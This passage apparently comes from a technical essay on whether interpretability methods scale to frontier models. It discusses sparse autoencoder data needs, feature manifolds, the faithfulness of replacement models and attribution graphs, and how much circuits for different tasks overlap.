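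Rare features also take a lot of data to find. To study how many distinct activations an SAE needs, separately from how many training steps, Koriagin and colleagues stored a fixed set of activations from Llama-3.1 8B and trained on it repeatedly. If a feature appears with probability *p*, a set of *U* independent activations lacks it with probability (1 − *p*)^*U*, and repeating the set cannot add it. A feature that appears once in a billion activations has an 85% chance of being absent from a set of 160 million.

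With enough training, a dictionary of 16,000 latents came close to its best performance once its training set held 20 to 40 million different activations. The number of activations needed doubled each time the dictionary doubled in size, reaching 160 to 320 million for 128,000 latents, so the ratio stayed at roughly 1,200 to 2,400 activations per latent.

This fits the frequency rule from Claude. If a dictionary with *N* latents learns concepts that appear about once in *N* tokens, and needs 1,200 × *N* activations, then each of its rarest concepts appears about 1,200 times in training. Templeton and colleagues expected the same proportionality, assuming that a feature must appear some fixed number of times for an SAE to learn it.

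A billion latents would then need about 1.2 trillion different activations, which would take up 10 petabytes if each were the same size as an activation from Llama-3.1 8B. That would be expensive but not absurd. For 24 trillion latents, the same ratio gives about 3 × 10^16 activations, about 70 times as many as the convergence trend for GPT-4 implied. Koriagin and colleagues tested only an eightfold range of dictionary sizes, so both figures are rough guides at best.

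### When latents pile up on one feature

So far, the assumption has been that a larger dictionary at least uses most of its new latents for new features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) explains how that assumption could fail.

Some features have more than one dimension. For example, a model might represent the days of the week as points around a circle. The circle is then a feature manifold, a continuous set of values that belong to one feature. Two or three latents can describe it roughly, but an SAE may lower its loss slightly more by using dozens, each covering a short arc. Michaud and colleagues saw SAEs do this on artificial data.

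Michaud and colleagues model the SAE as having *N* latents to divide among features. Feature *i* appears with probability *p*_i and gets *n*_i latents, which leave a loss of *L*_i(*n*_i) whenever the feature appears. The best division minimises the sum of *p*_i × *L*_i(*n*_i). They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that features do not interfere with one another, though they acknowledge that neither is quite true of real SAEs.

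If one latent describes each feature fully, a dictionary of *N* latents does best by covering the *N* most common features. The remaining loss comes from the rarer features it leaves out.

For manifolds, suppose that the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature falls as *i*^−(1+α), and that the loss on each feature falls as *n*^−β. (These are not the α and β of the GPT-4 fit.) The derivation has three steps:

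1. At the best division, moving a latent from one feature to another gains nothing, so *p*_i × *n*_i^−(1+β) is the same for every feature that has any latents. This makes *n*_i proportional to *i*^−γ, where γ = (1+α)/(1+β).
2. The rarest feature found, number *D*, gets about one latent. So *n*_i is about (*D*/*i*)^γ, and the total is *N* = *D*^γ × (1 + 2^−γ + 3^−γ + … + *D*^−γ).
3. If α is less than β, then γ is below 1 and the sum in brackets grows as *D*^(1−γ), so *N* grows in proportion to *D*. If α is greater than β, then γ is above 1 and the sum levels off at a constant, so *N* grows as *D*^γ.

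In the first case, doubling the dictionary doubles the number of features it finds. In the second, the number found grows only as *N*^((1+β)/(1+α)), and the share of latents that correspond to distinct features falls towards zero.

If α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 1.1/1.5 ≈ 0.73, so a dictionary with ten times as many latents captures about 5.4 times as many features, and one with a thousand times as many captures about 160 times as many. When the constant from the sum is included, a dictionary of 100 million latents would capture only about 300,000 features.

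A single manifold can cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case with α = 0.5 in which only the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature needed just one latent. With β much smaller than α, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents went to the manifold. For β = 0.1, the next latent on the manifold would lower the loss by about 1.6 × 10^−10, and so would a latent for a new feature, because the three-millionth feature is so rare.

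The loss curve doesn't show which case applies. The loss falls as *N*^−α in the first case and as *N*^−β in the second, so both produce a straight line on a log-log plot. GPT-4's reducible error falls with an exponent of about 0.16, which could be either α or β. If it is α, the 128-fold increase from 131,072 latents to 16.8 million finds 128 times as many features. If it is β, and α is 0.5, the same increase finds about 43 times as many.

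### Whether real dictionaries do this

Michaud and colleagues leave the question open, but their main result on artificial data is reassuring. When a feature's strength varied as well as its direction, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. A feature with eight dimensions would then take up about 16 latents. On hollow spheres of higher dimension, SAEs could use at least 10,000 latents without their loss levelling off, and β was about 0.05 for spheres with six to eight dimensions. But every point on a hollow sphere is the same distance from the centre, as if a feature could only be active at one strength.

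Varying strength is probably the more realistic case. Olah's account of multidimensional features in the July issue requires it, since each point on the manifold extends into a ray as the feature's intensity varies. Michaud and colleagues say this is probably the strongest argument against the harmful case, but they aren't sure whether it holds for manifolds that ripple through many extra dimensions.

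They also looked for crowding in real SAEs. If thousands of latents shared a manifold with few dimensions, many would point in almost the same direction as their nearest neighbour. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, very few did. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents that were nearly parallel to another, but in the one dictionary they examined closely, the neighbour was always a dead latent.

Estimates of α are much weaker. In two Gemma SAEs, latent frequency fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, which Michaud and colleagues take to suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the slope is −(1+α), so slopes this shallow would make α negative and put the SAEs on the safe side of the threshold. Their other estimate, based on the scaling laws for language models, ranges from 0.07 to 0.34.

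The Claude dictionaries provide further but ambiguous evidence. In the model, the frequency of the rarest feature found falls as *N*^−(1+α) in the safe case and as *N*^−(1+β) in the harmful one. From the smallest Claude dictionary to the largest, the number of live latents grew about 11-fold, and the threshold frequency fell by roughly the same factor. A safe case with α = 0.5 doesn't fit, because it would have lowered the threshold about 38-fold. The data fit either a safe case with α close to zero or a harmful one with β close to zero.

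### What the error consists of

If an SAE's unexplained variance came entirely from missing features, a larger dictionary would eventually recover it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They use "dark matter" for all the unexplained variance, which is broader than Olah's use of the term for rare features.

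A linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs. Another linear function could predict most of the variation in the error's size, usually 70% to 95%. Large SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as small ones. Forecasters can therefore use a small SAE to predict where a large one will fail, but adding latents does not fix the hardest cases.

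Engels and colleagues then split the error into a part they could predict linearly and a part they could not. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, with *k* fixed, the linear part shrank as the dictionary grew, while the nonlinear part stayed about the same. The new latents apparently captured some of the linear part. In other layers the nonlinear part seemed to fall a little, but there were too few SAEs to be sure.

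Several tests suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features than the linear part. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part, the differences were modest: the SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. A better method of choosing which latents to activate reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so a poor choice of latents is not the main cause of the nonlinear part.

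Zaher and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for part of the remaining error. Any *k* latents can produce only points in a flat space of at most *k* dimensions. If the activations lie on a curved surface, a flat piece fits well near one point and worse further away. The researchers trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces, varying the curvature and the number of dimensions independently. The number of dimensions mostly determined how fast the error fell, while curvature was the best predictor of the error remaining with the largest dictionary. SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

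In the Gemma models, the layers with more curvature also had higher floors, but Zaher and colleagues could estimate a floor for only six layers. They do not claim that the floor is permanent. The largest dictionary on the artificial surfaces had 4,096 latents, and enough small flat pieces can approximate any curve.

The position of the floor is uncertain even where the data are good. On Llama-3.1 8B, Koriagin and colleagues fitted the explained variance as

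*EV* = 0.760 − 0.328 × *D*^−0.486 − 0.440 × *N*_eff^−0.477

where *N*_eff is the number of training activations, with a discount for repeats. (The constants match their results if *D*, the dictionary size, is in thousands and *N*_eff is in millions.) At their largest training budget, doubling the dictionary from 16,000 latents raised the explained variance by 2.8 percentage points, the next doubling by 2.2 and the one after that by 1.7. The law treats these shrinking gains as the approach to a ceiling of 76%. On that reading, four times as many latents would halve the gap that is due to dictionary size, compared with 71 times for GPT-4's reducible error.

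But the gains would also shrink if the larger dictionaries had not finished training, and the 128,000-latent one was still improving as its training budget grew. Fitting a power law with no ceiling to the same four results gives an exponent of only about 0.10. The fits with and without a ceiling differ little between 16,000 and 128,000 latents but greatly at a billion.

The 76% comes from dictionaries with 32 latents active on average, so it is not a limit on what any SAE can recover from that layer. When Koriagin and colleagues trained another type of SAE on the same activations, it settled at about 100 active latents and explained 76.3% of the variance with a dictionary of just 32,000. They also found that lower error did not guarantee cleaner latents. In two of the three dictionary sizes they tested, reconstruction improved as the SAE saw more varied data, but feature absorption got worse.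 Absorption occurs when a latent for a general property fails to activate in some cases because a more specific latent has taken them over.

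## How well a replacement reproduces the whole model

Even if a dictionary has a low reconstruction error, the model may no longer work when it runs on the reconstruction. Researchers test this by inserting the reconstruction into the model and measuring how much the model's loss rises. Loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. Measuring this rise is the most direct test of how much of the whole model an explanation covers.

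### One dictionary, two scores

Gao and colleagues published two scores for their 16-million-latent dictionary, both describing the same rise in loss. One is the figure of 10% of GPT-4's compute mentioned earlier, and the other is that the dictionary recovers 98.2% of the loss.

The 98.2% uses zero ablation as its baseline:

score = (*L*_zero − *L*_SAE) / (*L*_zero − *L*_intact)

Here *L*_intact is the model's normal loss, *L*_SAE is its loss with the reconstruction inserted, and *L*_zero is its loss when every activation at that layer is zero. Zeroing the residual stream erases everything the model has computed about the text up to that layer. Gao and colleagues point out that the resulting loss is so high that even a very poor explanation can get a high score.

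Some invented numbers show how the two scores fit together. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2 and the zeroed model a loss of 12. A score of 98.2% then means a loss of 2.18 with the dictionary inserted. Suppose also that the last tenfold increase in training compute had lowered the loss from 2.18 to 2. Inserting the dictionary then does as much damage as taking away 90% of the compute. If loss falls as a power of compute, other scores convert as follows:

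| Score against zero ablation | Loss | Training compute that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.00 | 0.002% |
| 98.2% | 2.18 | 10% |
| 99% | 2.10 | 27% |
| 99.8% | 2.02 | 77% |

The compute measure suits extrapolation better because small differences in loss between frontier models correspond to large differences in compute. A new model's loss may be only slightly lower than its predecessor's, so an explanation that adds 0.18 to the loss could miss most of what the new model does better. The zero-ablation score barely reflects this. If developers trained the invented model with ten times as much compute and a dictionary still added 0.18 to its loss, the score would stay at 98.2%, while the compute equivalent would fall from 10% to about 8%.

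Calculating the compute measure requires knowing how the model's loss depends on compute, which usually only the developer knows. The measure also averages over all text, so it doesn't show which abilities the explanation misses. In this case, the dictionary replaced activations at only one layer, while the rest of GPT-4 ran as usual and remained unexplained.

### Replacing every MLP

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all of a model's MLPs at once with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a dictionary of latents. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained CLTs with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer research model, and with up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's production models.

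With the largest CLT in place, the 18-layer model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. But every attention head was still the original, so even perfect agreement would have left attention unexplained.

Errors compound across layers, which is one reason the figure isn't higher. Each layer works from the slightly wrong output of the layers before it, so the CLT receives activations unlike those it was trained on.

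The 50% figure comes from the research model, though it is sometimes taken as a result about Claude. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still gives about 50% for full replacement in November 2026, and a search found no newer figure for a production model.

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a CLT on GPT-2 small and reported 59% token accuracy. The CLT had 589,824 latents, or 16 for every MLP neuron in the model.

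Such percentages are hard to judge without a baseline, because many tokens are easy to predict. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compares a 7-billion-weight reasoning model with its base model, which lacks the reasoning training. The two already agreed on 61% of tokens.

### Graphs that match by construction

Since full replacement fails so often, Ameisen and colleagues mostly study one prompt at a time, using what they call a local replacement model. They build it in three steps:

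1. Run the original model on the prompt and freeze its attention patterns and normalisation factors.
2. Replace the MLPs with the CLT.
3. At each layer and token position, add an error term equal to whatever the CLT got wrong.

The local model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, no matter how inaccurate the CLT is. Ameisen and colleagues then draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the possible outputs. Each edge shows the direct effect of one node on another.

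Because the output always matches, the quality of a graph depends on how much influence comes from error terms. The replacement score is the share of influence from prompt to output that travels only through other nodes. The completeness score is more lenient because it gives partial credit. In one example, a CLT's graph scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, while a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer scored 0.37 and 0.78. Later improvements have been modest. *Cross-Layer TopK* lets the number of active latents vary between layers, which raised the average replacement score on 100 prompts by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008.

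Even these partial explanations are large. The full graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. For one prompt that ends partway through an acronym, the pruned graph explaining a single token had a completeness score of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 nodes and 0.58 with 27.

Error terms have no inputs, so tracing causes back through the graph stops at any error term. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request that was written in scrambled capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had led the model to refuse.

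Because attention is frozen, the graph also can't show why the model attends to one token rather than another. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but omits the interesting part, which is why the model attended to that token. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise shows that the model marked option B as correct, but not how it identified 1945 as the right year.

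*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the Anthropic team's companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, reports that the team's graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. The researchers chose the prompts and judged what counted as satisfying, so the figure doesn't mean they can explain a quarter of what Haiku does.

### The right output by the wrong route

A replacement can also match the original model's output while computing it differently. To test for this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to activations in the local replacement model and the original, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew much larger over further layers.

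Larger CLTs did slightly worse on this test, although they had lower reconstruction error and matched the original model's output more often. A forecast would therefore show faithfulness improving as dictionaries grow if it were based on output agreement, but getting slightly worse if it were based on this test.

The cross-layer design may be part of the cause. Because a latent can write to every later layer, a CLT can collapse a long chain of steps into one. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed a path through seven Copenhagen latents in a row, and the CLT put them all in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, but it can hide real steps. In *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* (2026), Lange and colleagues trained CLTs on a toy model whose circuits they knew. The CLTs sometimes rewrote a multi-step circuit as a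 sum of one-step circuits that behaved the same way, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this.

Goodfire found a possible case of this on the greater-than task. Earlier work had found neurons in GPT-2 small that suppress years before the one in the prompt and promote later ones. The CLT had latents that promote large numbers, but the most influential one for the ending "18" had much the same effect whatever the starting year, so it could promote 62 even after 90.

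### Better reconstruction, worse predictions

The scaling laws for dictionaries would also forecast how well a replacement works if lower reconstruction error always meant better predictions. Gao and colleagues found a clean power law connecting reconstruction error to prediction quality for GPT-4 and GPT-2 small, as long as they changed only the size of the dictionary.

When different kinds of replacement are compared, one that reconstructs MLP outputs less accurately can still match the original model's predictions more closely. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) built replacements from a model's own neurons by keeping only the most active ones in each layer and passing their output through a small trained correction. These replacements reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately than transcoders did, but their predictions were closer to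 the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. The pattern held across several models. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the correction partly to reduce KL divergence but used transcoders that other groups had already released. The neurons also did worse than the Gemma transcoders on replacement score. Still, if a simple correction can improve predictions this much without a matching improvement in reconstruction, a law fitted to reconstruction error can't reliably forecast how faithful the whole model will be.

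### Testing the explanation as well as the parts

All the scores so far test whether a set of parts can replace the model, and none of them requires anyone to understand the parts. A dictionary of 16 million uninterpretable latents would get the same score as one with a correct description of every latent.

Causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety group Redwood Research, tests the descriptions. Suppose the explanation is that an attention head's output depends only on whether the current name has occurred before. If the name has occurred before, the tester replaces the head's output with its output on an unrelated sentence in which the current name is also a repeat. The swap should make no difference if the description is right. The tester makes such swaps throughout the model at once, using random inputs for any part that is irrelevant according to the explanation. The model should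 perform as well as before only if the explanation captures everything that matters to its performance.

Another approach is to simulate the latents from their descriptions. Gao and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small. For each latent, a program collected up to 16 texts that activated it, cut each text down to the shortest ending that still activated it, and substituted wildcards for any tokens that made no difference. The researchers used these patterns to predict each latent's activity on new text, then rebuilt the model's activations from the predictions alone.

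The patterns explained more of GPT-2 small than pairs of adjacent words did, but that is a weak baseline. Their quality varied widely. For one latent, 97% of the predicted activations were real, and the patterns predicted 56% of the real activations. For another, the figures were 6% and 5%. Larger and sparser dictionaries did better. The method can express only very simple patterns, so it probably understates what a person could explain.

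Compact proofs set an even stricter standard. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a method in which researchers turn their explanation of a model into a program that reads the model's weights and returns a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy. Running the model on every possible input would give the exact accuracy, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length. There are 16.8 million possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, and about 10^47 possible ten-token texts with a vocabulary of 50,000. A good explanation lets the program cover many inputs with one argument, which shortens the proof. If the explanation is also faithful, the guaranteed minimum will be close to the real accuracy.

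*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross and colleagues, 2024) used explanations of small models to prove guarantees about their performance. The models were one-layer transformers without MLPs that pick the largest number in a list. Better understanding of a model led to shorter proofs. The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all the errors push the same way, so the guarantee weakens as they accumulate. A frontier model has many more places for such errors to arise. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to settle for arguments about typical cases.

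### A score of zero

In December 2025, Leo Gao, lead author of the GPT-4 dictionary paper and the work on weight-sparse models, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a defence of trying to understand networks completely. Gao writes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics researchers can think of, so the field has to measure progress with weaker ones. The circuits in weight-sparse models, for example, pass an ablation test that is weaker than full causal scrubbing.

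Gao sees this as a healthy state for a field, with plenty of room to improve, but it's a serious problem for extrapolation. When everything scores zero, the metric can't show whether the techniques are getting closer to full understanding, or whether larger models are further from it than small ones.

One commenter on the post objected that no one can fully understand an AI model, because models absorb much of the world's detail and no person can hold it all in mind. People could look up the parts relevant to each question, but the commenter argued that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because they would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. Software could store the detail for them, but the same proof would still be needed.

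### Models with fewer than 1,500 parameters

The research group ARC uses *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters (weights), to show how far away full understanding is. The largest model that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC has put substantial effort into a model with 432 parameters but failed to fully understand it.

The 432-parameter model takes ten numbers and correctly identifies the position of the second largest 95.3% of the time. To ARC, explaining the model means working out that accuracy from the weights, without running the model on examples. A practical test is whether this gives a more accurate estimate than random sampling does with the same amount of computation.

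For full understanding, ARC uses a stricter test called surprise accounting. It adds up, in bits, the surprise in each fact about the weights that had to be checked for the explanation, plus whatever surprise the explanation leaves in the model's accuracy. The total should be no more than the bits of optimisation that went into selecting the model during training. For a 10-parameter model that compares two numbers, the total is about 40 bits. Of these, 14 are for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 are for which of two coefficients is larger in each of four regions, and 22 are for two near-exact matches between coefficients. ARC considers the total a plausible match for the optimisation involved.

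ARC reached this result largely by checking every case, which stops working as models get deeper because the number of cases grows exponentially. In the 432-parameter model, it looked for features instead and found that five of the 16 neurons track quantities such as the largest number so far, or the largest with one recent number left out. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron model by hand that gets 99% right. But most of the trained model's other 11 neurons are densely connected, and ARC couldn't match them to the neurons of its hand-built model or keep track of its approximation errors. It therefore still couldn't calculate how often the trained model would succeed.

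Even the small models that researchers usually describe as fully reverse-engineered may not meet this standard. ARC argues that language models can easily do the same tasks as its tiny models, so we practically have to understand the tiny models before we can understand large ones. This argument is persuasive as a case for the standard, but less persuasive as evidence that large models are as hard to understand per parameter. A model with 16 neurons has to use each of them for several purposes, while a larger model might do the same task more cleanly.

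*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports some progress on the practical test. Its method uses a network's weights to estimate the expected output more efficiently than sampling does, but for wide networks with random weights. Trained networks are harder because the method would have to account for the structure that training puts into the weights.

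### Faithfulness across model sizes

A forecast for frontier models requires taking one of these measures in the same way on the whole of several models that differ mainly in size. A search found no such series with a reported trend. Gao and colleagues varied the size of the subject model, but the trend they reported was in reconstruction error. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, trained transcoders on models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion weights, mainly to compare transcoders with SAEs. Yan and colleagues tracked the quality of their replacements in three Qwen2.5 models, but replaced only one matrix in each.

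Ameisen and colleagues report reconstruction errors for two models. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had an error of about 11.5%, with 88 latents active per token. The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had three times as many latents, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. This fits the idea that larger models are harder to replace. But the two CLTs had different training data and sparsity settings, and neither error measures how well the whole replacement predicts text.

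*What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) seems to point the other way. Its replacement models agreed with the originals 98.7% of the time for Qwen-3 0.6B and 14B, and 97.3% for 4B and 8B. The test used 50 prompts for each of three narrow tasks, such as choosing whether to add, update or delete a stored fact. The smallest and largest models had a different type of transcoder from the other two. If the test kept the error terms that the researchers add when tracing circuits, agreement would automatically be close to perfect.

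The closest thing to a fixed protocol is a set of transcoders that Google DeepMind released for Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion weights. They share a training set-up, have about 262,000 latents per layer, and activate between 41 and 47 latents per token. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured KL divergence with these transcoders to compare them with neurons within each model, not to fit a trend across model sizes.

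Even this series would not settle what to hold fixed as models grow. Every model has the same number of latents, so the smallest has about 38 per MLP neuron and the largest only 12. Two-thirds of the way through the network, the share of latents that closely match a single neuron rises from 5.9% in the smallest model to 37.1% in the largest, which Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute to the larger models having more neurons for the same number of latents. If faithfulness fell across the series, the cause could be the larger models or their having fewer latents per neuron.

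## From circuits for single behaviours to a whole model

A replacement model covers all of a model's behaviour at once, but so far not very faithfully. The alternative is to explain one behaviour at a time and then combine the circuits. The size of the combined explanation depends on the size of each circuit, the number of behaviours, and how much the circuits overlap. Most extrapolations from a single circuit don't account for the last two.

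### The union of all circuits

Number the model's behaviours from 1 to *K*, and let *C*_i be the circuit for behaviour *i*. Together, the circuits use

total = |*C*_1 ∪ *C*_2 ∪ … ∪ *C*_K|

edges. This is the size of their union, which counts each edge once, however many circuits contain it.

Suppose that every circuit has *s* edges, and that a share *r* of each new circuit's edges already appears in the circuits found before it. The first circuit contributes *s* edges and each later one adds (1 − *r*)*s*, so

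total = *s* + (*K* − 1)(1 − *r*)*s*

Suppose two models each have 100,000 behaviours, with 1,000 edges per behaviour. In the first, each new circuit reuses 99% of its edges from earlier circuits, so it adds 10 new edges and the total is about 1 million. In the second, each reuses only 10%, so it adds 900 and the total is about 90 million. Measuring a single circuit would give 1,000 edges in either model.

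Comparing pairs of circuits doesn't give *r* either. If every behaviour drew its 1,000 edges at random from the same pool of 1 million, two circuits would share one edge on average and would look unrelated. Yet all 100,000 circuits together would use at most those 1 million edges, about the same total as with 99% reuse.

The total also can't exceed the number of edges in the model. CodeLlama-13B has 3.88 million, so 100,000 circuits of 1,000 edges would have to reuse at least 96% of their edges on average. The 90-million case is possible only in a model with many more edges, or if circuits are measured in a finer unit than edges.

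This limits the number of parts but not how much explanation they need. An edge used in a thousand behaviours needs only one description if it does the same job in all of them, but a thousand if its job is different each time. Evidence that circuits share parts therefore helps a forecast only if the shared parts do the same thing in each circuit.

### Sharing depends on the unit

The most direct evidence comes from *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), which compared circuits for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion weights. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and two sets of school science questions.

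For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they used EAP-IG to score every unit and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit was the set of units that appeared in at least half of these prompt circuits. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLPs as the units, and once with single MLP neurons.

Typically, 88.6% of a prompt's circuit belonged to the task's circuit when the circuits were made of heads and MLPs, compared with 3.9% when they were made of neurons. So the same heads and MLPs are important on nearly every prompt for a task, while most of the important neurons change from prompt to prompt.

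Li and Subramani then removed each task's circuit and measured how much accuracy fell on all six tasks. Removing a task's own heads and MLPs reduced its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's did. For neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. Neuron circuits for different tasks barely overlapped, except those for the two sets of science questions.

They repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B with SAE latents as the units:

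| Unit in Gemma-2-2B | Number available | Average task circuit | Share of a prompt's circuit that is in the task's circuit | Extra damage to the circuit's own task (% of normal accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | 234 | about 23 | 91–100% | −0.2 |
| Neurons | 239,616 | 2,242 | 9.4% | 29.7 |
| SAE latents | 425,984 | 226 | 17.3% | 28.3 |

The high reuse of heads and MLPs is weak evidence about the total. Gemma-2-2B has only 26 MLPs, and a typical circuit contains more than 20 of them, so two typical circuits must overlap heavily. Two tasks that share an MLP may also use different neurons among its 9,216, and the neuron results suggest that they mostly do.

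The low overlap between neuron circuits can't be extrapolated far either. Gemma-2-2B has room for only about 107 non-overlapping circuits of 2,242 neurons each. Circuits for six tasks can easily use different neurons, but circuits of that size for 100,000 tasks would have to reuse 99.9% of their neurons on average.

Latent circuits are a tenth the size of neuron circuits, but the selection rule could account for most of the difference. A prompt's neuron circuit was the top 10% of all neurons in the model, about 24,000. Its latent circuit was the top 10% of the latents with a nonzero score on that prompt, about 1,100 to 3,100. The neuron circuits were therefore already 8 to 22 times as large before the researchers looked for units that recurred.

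Still, removing 226 latents did about as much damage as removing 2,242 neurons, so each latent seems to capture more of the task. But the latents describe the residual stream, which includes the attention heads' output, while the neurons cover only the MLPs. The latent count also excludes the SAEs' errors, which the researchers left in place and which ranged from 6% to 53% of the variance on these prompts. According to Li and Subramani, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that neuron circuits were as sparse as latent circuits.

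In IOI, 256 latents appeared for at least half the prompts, but removing all of them left the model's accuracy at 100%. Removing each prompt's own top latents made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the common latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that pick out the name differ between prompts. IOI might therefore be one behaviour with one circuit when counted in heads, but it looks more like a family of behaviours when counted in latents. A finer unit can thus increase *K* as well as *s*.

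### Sharing between language and arithmetic

Tasks overlap less in their edges than in their heads and MLPs. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, studied ten tasks in five models with up to 8 billion weights. Some tasks were pure arithmetic, some were pure language, such as subject-verb agreement, and others were in between, such as spelling out a formula without calculating it. For each task, they kept the 2.5% of edges with the highest EAP-IG scores, then tested how well that circuit performed the other nine tasks.

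Circuits for different tasks generally shared few edges, and what the model had to do mattered more than how the question was written. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit found on sums written in digits had a faithfulness of 0.53 on sums written in words, close to the 0.57 of the circuit found on sums in words. Its faithfulness on subject-verb agreement was −0.01.

The separation is less clean in the other direction. The agreement circuit scored 0.24 on sums in digits, where the arithmetic circuit scored only 0.60. The circuit for word problems did as well on those sums as the arithmetic circuit, with no more edges. A collection that already included word problems might therefore need few new edges for sums in digits.

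Kisako and colleagues suggest that a small set of edges may account for much of a model's performance on several tasks, so counting shared edges can understate how much the tasks depend on the same parts of the model. The count is still the right quantity for calculating the size of the circuits' union, but it doesn't show how many of the unshared edges either task needs.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* provides some evidence that many single-behaviour circuits are unnecessary. Rai, Geva and Yao searched for one circuit on an equal mixture of arithmetic prompts and entity-binding prompts, which require keeping track of which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B, the mixed circuit scored 0.92 on arithmetic, the same as a circuit found on arithmetic alone, and 0.70 on entity binding, compared with 0.60 for a circuit found on entity binding alone.

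Each of the three circuits contained 5% of the model's edges. The mixed circuit did arithmetic as well as the arithmetic circuit, though it contained only 43% of that circuit's edges. Adding up circuits of a fixed size could therefore greatly overstate the total number of edges needed.

### One task, several circuits

The same researchers tested whether one circuit is enough for one task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the subject matter or the number of items but not the rule for the right answer. They found a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small and two models with 7 to 8 billion weights, then tested each circuit on other variants of the same task.

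In only 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

A one-way result is less damaging to a forecast than it sounds, because the circuit that works on both variants could replace the one that works on only one. The right count of behaviours would then lie between a count based on the four tasks and one based on the 32 variants.

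Edge overlap was a poor predictor of which circuits would transfer. Median overlap (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way, and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. Changes in wording did not always prevent transfer, as none of the arithmetic or sequence-completion pairs failed in both directions.

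### Skills learned in order of frequency

Since nobody has a list of a language model's behaviours, estimates of *K* have to come from theory. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model's knowledge and skills come in indivisible pieces called quanta. A quantum might be a fact, or a skill such as continuing a numbered list.

The argument from quanta to model size has four steps:

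1. Some quanta are useful more often than others. The *k*-th most useful one helps on a share of predictions proportional to *k*^−(α+1).
2. Training teaches the most useful quanta first, so a model that has learned *n* of them has the first *n* on the list.
3. The remaining loss comes from the quanta it has not learned. Adding up their frequencies gives a reducible loss proportional to *n*^−α.
4. If each quantum takes up *C* weights, a model with *N* weights learns about *N*/*C* of them, and its reducible loss is proportional to *N*^−α.

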